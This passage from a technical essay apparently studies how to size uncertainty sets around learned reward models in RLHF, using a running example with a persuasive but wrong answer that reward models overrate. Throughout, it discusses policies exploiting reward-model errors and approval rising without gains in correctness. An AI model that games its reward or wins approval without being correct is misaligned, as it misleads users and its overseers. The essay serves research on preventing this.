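As the correlation ρ between judges rises, they appear to agree more, but their mean becomes less reliable, because correlated judges, like correlated labels, are equivalent to fewer independent ones. In one audit, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. A developer who assumed independence and used the judges' disagreement to estimate the variance of the mean's error would get 0.11σ², about a sixth of the true value of σ²/1.5, or 0.67σ².

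Disagreement can still show where errors are more likely. *Wrong Together* (2026) used several language models to simulate users' answers. When the models estimated a difference between two quantities, they disagreed more on a randomly chosen unsound estimate than on a randomly chosen sound one about 87% of the time. Disagreement was less useful for estimates of absolute levels. Even after people took over the most disputed comparisons, about half of the remaining ones were still unresolved, whatever cutoff the researchers used. Disagreement helped the researchers decide what to check first, but low disagreement didn't guarantee that an estimate was right.

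Banerjee and colleagues found something similar when they used an ensemble of 20 reward models in training. They measured how often training left a language model worse than before, treating a separate reward model as the truth. For a model with seven billion parameters and the loosest limit on how far training could move it, this happened 64.3% of the time with the ordinary reward. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance from the reward lowered this only to 62.3%, while dividing each centred reward by its variance lowered it to 4.7%.

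Their successful method depends only on relative variances, so dividing by variances that were all six times too small would still favour the same answers. But a candidate set must have the right absolute size, because one that is six times too small can leave out the true objective.

### Five models on one line

In the running example, an ensemble can find the right direction and still get the size wrong. Suppose a developer trains five models on the assistant's original queries, starting each near a = b = 0.5. Each query provides information only about a + b, so every step of ordinary gradient training changes a and b by equal amounts. Training therefore brings a + b to 1 but leaves a − b unchanged.

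| Model | Weights at the start (a, b) | Weights after training | Slick wrong answer | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52, 0.47 | 0.525, 0.475 | 1.38 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.46, 0.50 | 0.480, 0.520 | 1.60 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.55, 0.49 | 0.530, 0.470 | 1.35 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.48, 0.56 | 0.460, 0.540 | 1.70 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.505, 0.495 | 1.48 | 1 |

All five models predict that people will pick the better answer 73% of the time, so the detection error between any two is 50%. They are draws from the identified set. They also disagree where they should, on the slick answer. Their scores for it have a standard deviation of 0.15, while their scores for the sound answer are identical.

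But the disagreement is far too small. The slick answer's mean score is 1.50 and its minimum is 1.35, so it beats the sound answer under both rules. The identified set also contains the weights (1, 0), under which the slick answer is worth −1. The entropy-penalised adversary can't reach those weights, however small the penalty, because it can only move weight among the five models. Subtracting λ times the variance would rank the sound answer higher if λ were above about 23, but only by giving the slick answer a lower score than any of the five models gives it.

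The ensemble's spread in this direction depends entirely on how the developer starts the models, so it would widen with different starting weights but not with more labels. If the developer drew each starting weight with a standard deviation of 0.2, the largest a among five models would typically be about 0.66. At that value, the slick answer is worth 0.68, and the minimum rule would choose the sound answer.

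In the direction that the queries do test, the models in this ensemble disagree too little. All five learn from the same answers and reach the same a + b, so they don't disagree about it even after only ten queries, when the 10% detection-error radius is 1.8. Bootstrapping corrects this by giving each model its own random resample of the answers. With many queries, the standard deviation of a + b across the models is then close to its standard error, and the 10% radius is 2.56 times that standard error. A developer could therefore estimate the economists' radius from a bootstrapped ensemble, but only for differences that the queries reveal.

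With real reward models, the developer also has to check that the members are hard to tell apart, because equally accurate models can predict different choice probabilities. If one model scores the better answer 1 point higher than the other answer and another model scores it 3 points higher, both predict the same winner, but about 16 people's choices would distinguish the models with a 10% error. The 25 models in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment had similar accuracies, which doesn't establish that their choice probabilities were similar. A developer can test for similar probabilities by applying the detection-error formula to each member's predictions on the queried pairs.

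### How many models are enough?

An ensemble of five also gives a poor estimate of its own variance. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error at √(2/(K − 1)) for K models with normally distributed scores, which is 71% for five models and 47% for ten. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 models. With five, a 90% confidence interval for the true variance runs from 0.42 to 5.6 times the estimate. These figures describe only how well five models represent the many others that the same procedure could have produced. They don't account for errors that all of those models share.

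The minimum rule has a different problem, because it becomes more cautious as the developer adds models. For normally distributed scores, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 42 is about 2.2 below it. More data makes the set smaller in the economists' method, but here a larger computing budget makes it larger without adding evidence about people's preferences.

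The choice of rule may matter less in practice than these differences suggest. Afrin and Shihab had five judges pick the best of 32 attempted solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems. Using the mean score produced a correct pick 10.0% of the time, while using the minimum and using a rule that penalised disagreement each did so 10.8% of the time, a difference well within the sampling error. However, an improvement would have been hard to detect because the solver was weak and 59% of the problems in the wider dataset had no correct attempt.

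### Making the members differ

Separate pretraining is the remedy with the best experimental support, but it takes a lot of compute and gives the developer no way to decide how much variety is enough. In the running example, the five models would start from more varied weights. Their variety would depend on the pretraining text and random seeds, not on a detection error or any limit on what people might value.

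A developer can also choose an ensemble's reward models for their differences. Halpern and colleagues added reward models one at a time, training each to reduce the remaining mismatch between the ensemble and people's vote shares. The models ranked new answers in clearly different ways, and the benefit of adding more levelled off at about six. But this variety comes from fitting the vote shares, so it may not extend to questions that nobody has voted on. On the assistant's original queries, adding a model that scores only correctness wouldn't improve the match with the votes.

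A more direct method is to train the members to agree with people's answers on the queried pairs and to disagree with one another everywhere else. On the original queries, two such models would move apart along the line a + b = 1 indefinitely, since (1001, −1000) fits as well as (1, 0), so the developer has to bound the size of the weights. If each weight vector can have length at most 1, the two models end up at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the minimum rule rejects the slick answer. These two models cover more of the line than the five random ones did, but the bound determines how much. Detection errors could still limit how far each model's a + b may move from the baseline.

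Disagreement can also help the developer decide what to ask next. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses the standard deviation across reward models to detect answers unlike the training data. In the running example, the five models agree exactly about the original pairs but differ slightly about whether a correct but dull answer beats a persuasive but wrong one. That difference is far too small to set the radius, but a developer who queried the pair with the most disagreement would still choose a pair of this new kind, and only a few such queries would separate (1, 0) from (0, 1).

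Using disagreement to set the size requires the reward models to disagree at least a little. Gleave and Irving found that choosing queries by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random. If all the models in an ensemble gave lists high scores, selecting queries by disagreement would provide no reason to ask people about lists.

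## Can the size be chosen by how well the resulting decisions perform?

Developers who use detection errors or measures of disagreement choose the radius before seeing how the resulting system behaves. They could instead tune the radius like any other setting in machine learning, by training one system at each of several radii, asking people to judge the outputs on new prompts, and keeping the radius whose system scores best.

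In the assistant example, straight-line radii of 0, 0.3 and 0.8 lead to the slick answer, the sound answer and a refusal, respectively. The best radius depends on what the judge values.

| Radius | Assistant's choice | Judge who values only correctness | Judge who values only persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slick wrong answer | −1 | 4 |
| 0.3 | Sound answer | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | Decline | 0 | 0 |

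Asking about the outputs separates these two judges, which the original queries can't do. The first judge prefers the sound answer to the slick one 88% of the time and the second only 5% of the time, so a single judgment distinguishes them with an error of about 8%. The developer also didn't have to guess which pair to ask about, because training at radius zero produced the disputed answer.

The comparison needn't take many judgments. Lee's formula puts the number needed to detect a 56–44 preference between two systems at about 730, so a knockout between five radii would take about 2,900.

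Using the same judgments to pick the winner and to report its score tends to make that score too high. If ten radii were equally good and their estimated scores had independent errors, the highest estimate would be too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dangerous version, in which a developer picks the most aggressive policy that still looks safe and so favours policies whose risk the data understate. The paper's method starts from a policy already known to be safe and limits how much more likely a new policy may make any action. It loosens the limit step by step, and only while every limit tried so far passes a safety test. A developer could search radii in the same order, from cautious to bold, and use fresh judgments for the final score.

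### Average performance against variability

In operations research, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, argue that the best average score is the wrong target. They study the penalty form of the economists' problem with a caution parameter δ equal to 1/θ, so that δ = 0 means full trust in the data. For small δ and a relative-entropy penalty, the robust decision nearly maximises

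average reward − (δ/2) × variance of the reward.

Suppose someone chooses a stake x and receives xY − x²/2, where Y is normal with mean 1 and variance 1. Fully trusting this distribution gives a stake of 1. With δ = 0.1, the stake falls to 0.91, which lowers the average reward by 0.8% and the variance by 17%. With δ = 0.2, the reductions are 2.8% and 31%. The loss in the average grows roughly with δ², while the drop in variance grows roughly with δ, so a little caution lowers the variance much more than the average. Gotoh and colleagues prove a general version of this result for concave rewards.

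Their portfolio example uses only 50 months of returns on ten industry portfolios. Choosing δ by average performance alone gives zero, which means no caution. Setting δ to 3 cuts the variance by 42% and lowers expected utility by 0.07%, and they consider anything from 2 to 5 reasonable. Sets built to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence correspond to δ values of 55, 58 and 63, far into the range where more caution gives up a lot of expected utility for little reduction in variance.

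Gotoh and colleagues estimate this trade-off without new data. They resample the records many times, solve the robust problem on each resample at every δ, and score the decisions on the full original sample. The same method would mislead the assistant's developer, because every resample of the original queries gives a fit with a = b and none gives the weights (1, 0). When a = b, the slick answer is worth one and a half times as much as the sound one.

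They also describe starting from a target and taking the largest radius whose worst case still meets it. If the developer requires the sound answer to be worth at least 0.5, the straight-line radius can be at most 0.35. Someone then has to justify the target instead of the radius.

### Radii from past errors

Another family of methods sets the radius from the size of earlier errors, usually with conformal prediction. Given 99 held-out errors, the developer takes the 90th smallest as the radius. A new error will then fall within it at least 90% of the time, provided that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change the probabilities.

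In *Conformal Robust Control of Linear Systems*, Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2024) draw a ball of this radius around a prediction of how an engineering system will behave, then design a controller for the worst system in the ball. The controller's regret stays below a limit with the chosen probability, and that limit rises with the size of the ball.

Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trains a network to predict a different radius for each day's stock market. Guo first trains the radius to match the 90th percentile of forecast errors, then adjusts it to improve the resulting investments. On test data, the radius covered only about 76% of errors. Guo attributes the shortfall to tuning for decisions and to a penalty on large radii, but coverage stayed near 75% when either was left out of training, so a change in the market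 may be part of the cause. When the percentile target was left out instead, the radius collapsed to 1 and covered no errors, and the annual return fell from 26% to a loss of 11%.

A further difficulty is that nobody observes the error in a reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gets around this by calibrating against recorded reward scores, so it needs scores as well as choices. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works from choices. It first builds a set of predicted choices that will contain a new person's actual choice with high probability. It then keeps every reward gap under which people's choices would fall in that set often enough.

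For the assistant's original queries, this gives no limit. A 90% guarantee for the reward needs a prediction that is right more than 90% of the time. People pick the worse answer in 27% of queries, so the prediction has to list both answers, and every reward gap is compatible with that. More labels don't change this. Rankings of several answers are more informative. With rankings of six answers, Liu and colleagues report sets of predicted rankings 2.8% smaller than those from standard training on the same kind of data, with almost the same accuracy on pairs.

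Their guarantee also depends on the model of choice. Suppose they aim for a 10% chance of missing the true gap, using predictions that miss 5% of choices. If real choice probabilities differ from the model's by 5 percentage points on average, the guaranteed limit on that chance doubles to 20%.

Conformal methods share a weakness when the radius is used in training. Training steers the system towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including ones it overrates, so the reward model's new errors no longer resemble its old ones.

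### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

Wang and colleagues choose the radius, δ, by how well the resulting decisions perform, and let it change during training. For each prompt, their candidate set contains every list of rewards whose total absolute difference from the learned rewards is at most δ. They begin with distributions of rewards across users, but prove that only the average reward of each answer matters. In the assistant example, the baseline rewards are 1.5 for the slick answer, 1 for the sound answer and 0 for declining. The set includes the objective that counts only correctness if δ is at least 2.5, because that objective changes only the slick answer's reward, from 1.5 to −1.

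With this set, both worst cases have simple formulas. Worst-case value is

average learned reward − δ × the largest probability that the policy gives any answer.

The adversary takes its whole budget away from the answer that the system gives most often. Worst-case regret is

δ + the maximum over answers of [ learned reward − δ × the answer's probability ] − average learned reward.

Here the adversary adds the whole budget to one high-scoring answer that the system rarely gives. The table shows how often, in percent, the best policy under each rule gives the slick answer, gives the sound answer or declines.

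| Budget δ | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 75 / 25 / 0 |
| 4 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 50 / 37.5 / 12.5 |
| 10 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 40 / 35 / 25 |

The worst-case value rule spreads probability evenly over a growing number of answers and stops using their ranking. The regret rule also spreads probability out, but keeps more of it on answers with higher learned rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned ranking is right, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case value policy at any budget.

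That condition fails in the assistant example if only correctness counts. At a budget of 1, the worst-case value policy then earns 0 on average, while the regret policy earns −0.5 because the regret policy gives the slick answer more often.

The decision rule matters even when the set is fixed. Suppose the only candidates are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Maximin on value gives the sound answer, which is worth 1 under both. Minimising the worst regret gives the slick answer 60% of the time, because always giving the sound answer would forgo 3 points if persuasiveness is what counts. Minimising regret guards against missed gains as well as losses, so it suits cases where a missed opportunity is as bad as an equally large harm.

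### What the experiment compared

Wang and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters against a small reward model and judged the results with a larger one. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives each method's highest improvement under the larger model, averaged over five runs. PPO and GRPO are standard training algorithms that use the learned reward as if it were correct.

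| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Regret, soft bonus, radius that grows with drift | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Regret, hard bonus | 1.17 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

The hard version gives the whole bonus to one sampled answer, while the soft version spreads it over several. The hard version is the cleaner comparison with the worst-case value method because both appear to use the same fixed budget. In that comparison, changing the rule from value to regret accounts for a rise from 0.79 to 1.17. But 1.17 is still below both methods that ignore uncertainty, so the lead over standard training also depends on the soft bonus and the changing radius.

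Wang and colleagues interpret the 0.79 as excessive pessimism, but their other measurements complicate this. At its peak, the worst-case value policy had moved about as far from the starting model as the best regret policy, and its learned reward had risen just as much, by 2.55 compared with 2.53. The pessimistic objective hadn't reduced the gain in learned reward, but more of that gain was spurious, so the policy was no safer.

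The 0.79 also comes from a single budget. At a budget of zero, the worst-case value method reduces to standard training, which reached 1.27 with GRPO. A developer who chose the budget by results would therefore have picked a smaller one. Wang and colleagues describe a search over more than 30 settings for their own method but no similar search for worst-case value. The experiment shows that worst-case value can do badly at a plausible-looking budget, but not how well it does at its best one.

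### A radius that grows with drift

The proposed radius is

constant + α × the relative entropy of the current policy from the starting policy.

To set the constant, the developer has the starting model answer a small pilot set of prompts and measures how much the learned rewards differ from the judge's. The developer then tunes α on held-out prompts. In the reported runs with a changing radius, the constant was zero and α was 10, so drift alone determined the radius.

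The reason for including drift is an inequality known as the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For any positive λ,

average error now ≤ (1/λ) × [ drift + log( the starting policy's average of exp(λ × error) ) ].

Suppose the reward model overrates 1% of the starting model's answers by 5 points and is right about the rest. The average error in a pilot would be 0.05. If training then makes the system give only the overrated answers, the average error rises to 5, and a constant measured at the start would miss nearly all of it. The drift is log 100, or about 4.6, and with λ = 1 the bound gives 5.5.

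A detection-error radius computed once from the queries has the same problem, because it doesn't change as training moves the policy. The ellipsoid does penalise unfamiliar answers more heavily, but only for differences that the features can express, whereas drift includes any change in what the system says.

Drift doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, though. A system that learns to answer in a different format may drift far without exploiting any error, and its radius still grows. Drift also measures distance from the starting model, which indicates distance from the preference data only if people compared answers like the ones that model gives.

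### The judge's blind spots

Any choice based on results depends on how those results are scored. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the larger reward model labelled the 20,000 comparisons used to fine-tune the smaller one, helped to select the settings, and produced the final scores. Training never used the larger model's scores directly, but any mistake passed on through its labels would count as success in the final scores.

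They repeated the comparison with two other learned rewards. The methods' results spread further apart with the one that agreed with the judge on 73.6% of pairs, and were close together with the one that agreed on 95.2%. Agreement that high suggests that little caution is needed, so a developer would choose a small radius even if the reward models agreed only because both overrate persuasive answers.

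Human judges have blind spots too. In the study by Wen and colleagues, approval rose after RLHF while correctness barely changed, so a developer who used those approvals to choose a radius would have had little reason to choose one above zero.

Testing can also miss rare failures. The experiment held out 512 prompts, so a problem that arises on one prompt in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of appearing among them. When a mistake is irreversible, a developer can't try several radii to see which one causes it.

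### Is the worst case believable?

A developer can examine the set without waiting for results by applying I. J. Good's condition, quoted by Hansen and Sargent, that the least favourable distribution must be reasonable. This distribution assigns probabilities to the candidate objectives so as to leave the decision-maker worst off even after choosing the best response to it.

Suppose (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the only candidates, and let q be the probability that only correctness counts. The slick answer is worth 4 − 5q on average and the sound answer is worth 1, so the sound answer is better only if q is above 60%. A developer who thinks 30% is more realistic shouldn't let maximin choose the sound answer.

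Hansen and Sargent inspect their worst-case models by listing the parameters next to the baseline's and plotting the range of consumption growth that each model predicts. In their second example, which also uses data on business income and dividends, growth averages 0.39% a quarter in the baseline. In the worst case, it averages about −0.10% for a half-life of 120 quarters and −0.30% for 60 quarters, so consumption shrinks forever. Readers can decide whether an investor would take that seriously. Hansen and Sargent also found that the worst case could make the slow-moving part of growth explode instead of dying away, so they restricted how persistent it could be.

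For a language model, the developer could proceed as follows:

1. Train a policy at the proposed radius and compute its worst-case objective. With Wang and colleagues' set and the regret rule, this means finding the sampled answer with the highest value of learned reward − δ × probability, and adding δ to its reward.
2. Use the worst-case objective to rank some ordinary answers, and convert the gaps into predicted choices.
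3. Ask people whether anyone could sensibly have those preferences.
4. If not, reduce the radius or rule out that kind of objective explicitly, then retrain and look at the new worst case.

In the assistant example, a budget of 1 allows a worst case in which the sound answer's reward rises from 1 to 2, half a point above the slick answer's. People would then prefer the sound answer to the slick one 62% of the time, which is plausible. A budget of 10 allows a worst case in which declining gets a reward of 10 while the sound answer stays at 1. Almost everyone would then prefer a refusal to a correct and convincing answer, which is implausible, so that budget is too large.

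The same check can narrow the range of weights along the line a + b = 1, which the data can't do. Weights of (1, 0) describe someone who cares only about correctness, and such people plausibly exist. Weights of (1001, −1000) describe someone who likes the sound answer but would rather have no answer if it were 1% more persuasive. Excluding the second pair is a judgment about what people value, and writing out the objective at least lets others dispute that judgment.

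Real reward models are harder to inspect, because a worst-case objective may differ from the baseline on millions of answers but look ordinary on the few that people read. The check is also better at finding sets that are too large than sets that are too small. For example, at a straight-line radius of 0.3, the worst weights for the slick answer are about (0.57, 0.21), which are believable, but the set leaves out (1, 0).
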